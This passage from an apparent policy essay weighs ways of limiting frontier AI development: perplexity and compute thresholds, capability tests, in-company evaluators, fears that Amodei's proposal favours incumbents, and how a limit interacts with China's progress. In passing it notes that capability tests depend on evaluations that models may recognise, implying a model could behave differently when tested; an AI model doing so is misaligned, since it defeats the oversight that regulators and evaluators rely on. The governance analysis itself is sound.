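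Companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one company splits a word into two tokens and its model has a perplexity of 3 on each. If a rival treats the word as a single token, an equally good model would have a perplexity of 9. Companies could correct for this by measuring per letter, but they would also have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have been trained on it.

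According to Diario TI, Pachocki has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss improvements from better software around the model, and such software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while its products became much more capable.

Inspectors could check compute more easily, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But a fixed limit on training compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier estimate, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold effective compute steady. Amodei discusses limits on compute but prefers capability thresholds. These don't have this problem, but they depend on tests that models may be able to recognise.

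Evaluators inside a company could see what tests and electricity bills don't show, such as whether staff are using a new model for forbidden research. So far they seem to have less access than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes this partly to trade secrets, which companies have good reason to protect even if they have no misconduct to hide. He also doubts that requiring companies to publish risk reports would achieve much if they only wanted to satisfy the letter of the law.

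A merged project would make some of this easier, since the government would own the project it was checking. But the government would also be inspecting itself, which would be a problem if it wanted to go faster.

### Would a limit protect the companies that already lead?

Critics on the left and right suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of a company that is winning.

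Karpf's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposed agreement between developers than to Amodei's proposed law, but the concern about costs applies to both. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the consulting firm Accenture is being paid $1 billion over five years by Anthropic to evaluate Anthropic. That $200 million a year is about 0.5% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure, but would be a fifth of the budget of a company that spent $1 billion a year.

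A small company might not need an expensive evaluation, and the law could exempt it until its models became dangerous. OpenAI recommended an exemption of this kind in 2023. But the exemption would have to end somewhere near the frontier, where a newcomer would start to compete seriously with the leaders.

A rule that developers support out of sincere concern about safety can still help them commercially. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation, while Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that its leaders believed their warnings. Both could be partly right about Anthropic.

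A limit could also make the frontier more crowded. If the leaders had to stop at some level of capability, slower companies could catch up. Given the mid-2026 gaps between developers, a six-month stop would let Google DeepMind and Meta catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and an 11-month stop would let all nine developers in the first section's table reach the same level. When the limit ended, no developer would have a lead that gave it time for safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an evenly matched race between developers who know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous kind. A limit that rose gradually would avoid a sudden restart, but regulators would have to keep it in place for as long as the danger lasted.

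### What if China doesn't slow down?

American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the gap is only four months, as Epoch AI found for open-weight models, it would use up more than a third. Unless China also slowed down, an American limit could last a few months at most before Chinese developers caught up.

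The lead might shrink more slowly than this suggests. Chinese developers probably owe some of their progress to methods they learned from American companies, and they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would limit how much compute China can add. thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially when judged by whether China could advance the frontier by itself.

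An agreement with China would remove the time limit, but it would need much stronger verification than an American law, because neither government would let the other's inspectors move freely around its data centres. The two countries agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That could help keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't restrict what either side builds.

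China is also where the two remedies differ most. A merger might lengthen the American lead by pooling chips, whereas a limit would shorten it. But a longer lead improves safety only if the people who hold it slow down, which a legal limit would require and a merger would not. The government could also relax a limit within weeks if China came too close. Reversing a merger would be much harder, because the government would have to take advanced AI away from the people who controlled it. A shared limit is therefore the better remedy to try first, even though nobody has yet agreed to one that they couldn't abandon.
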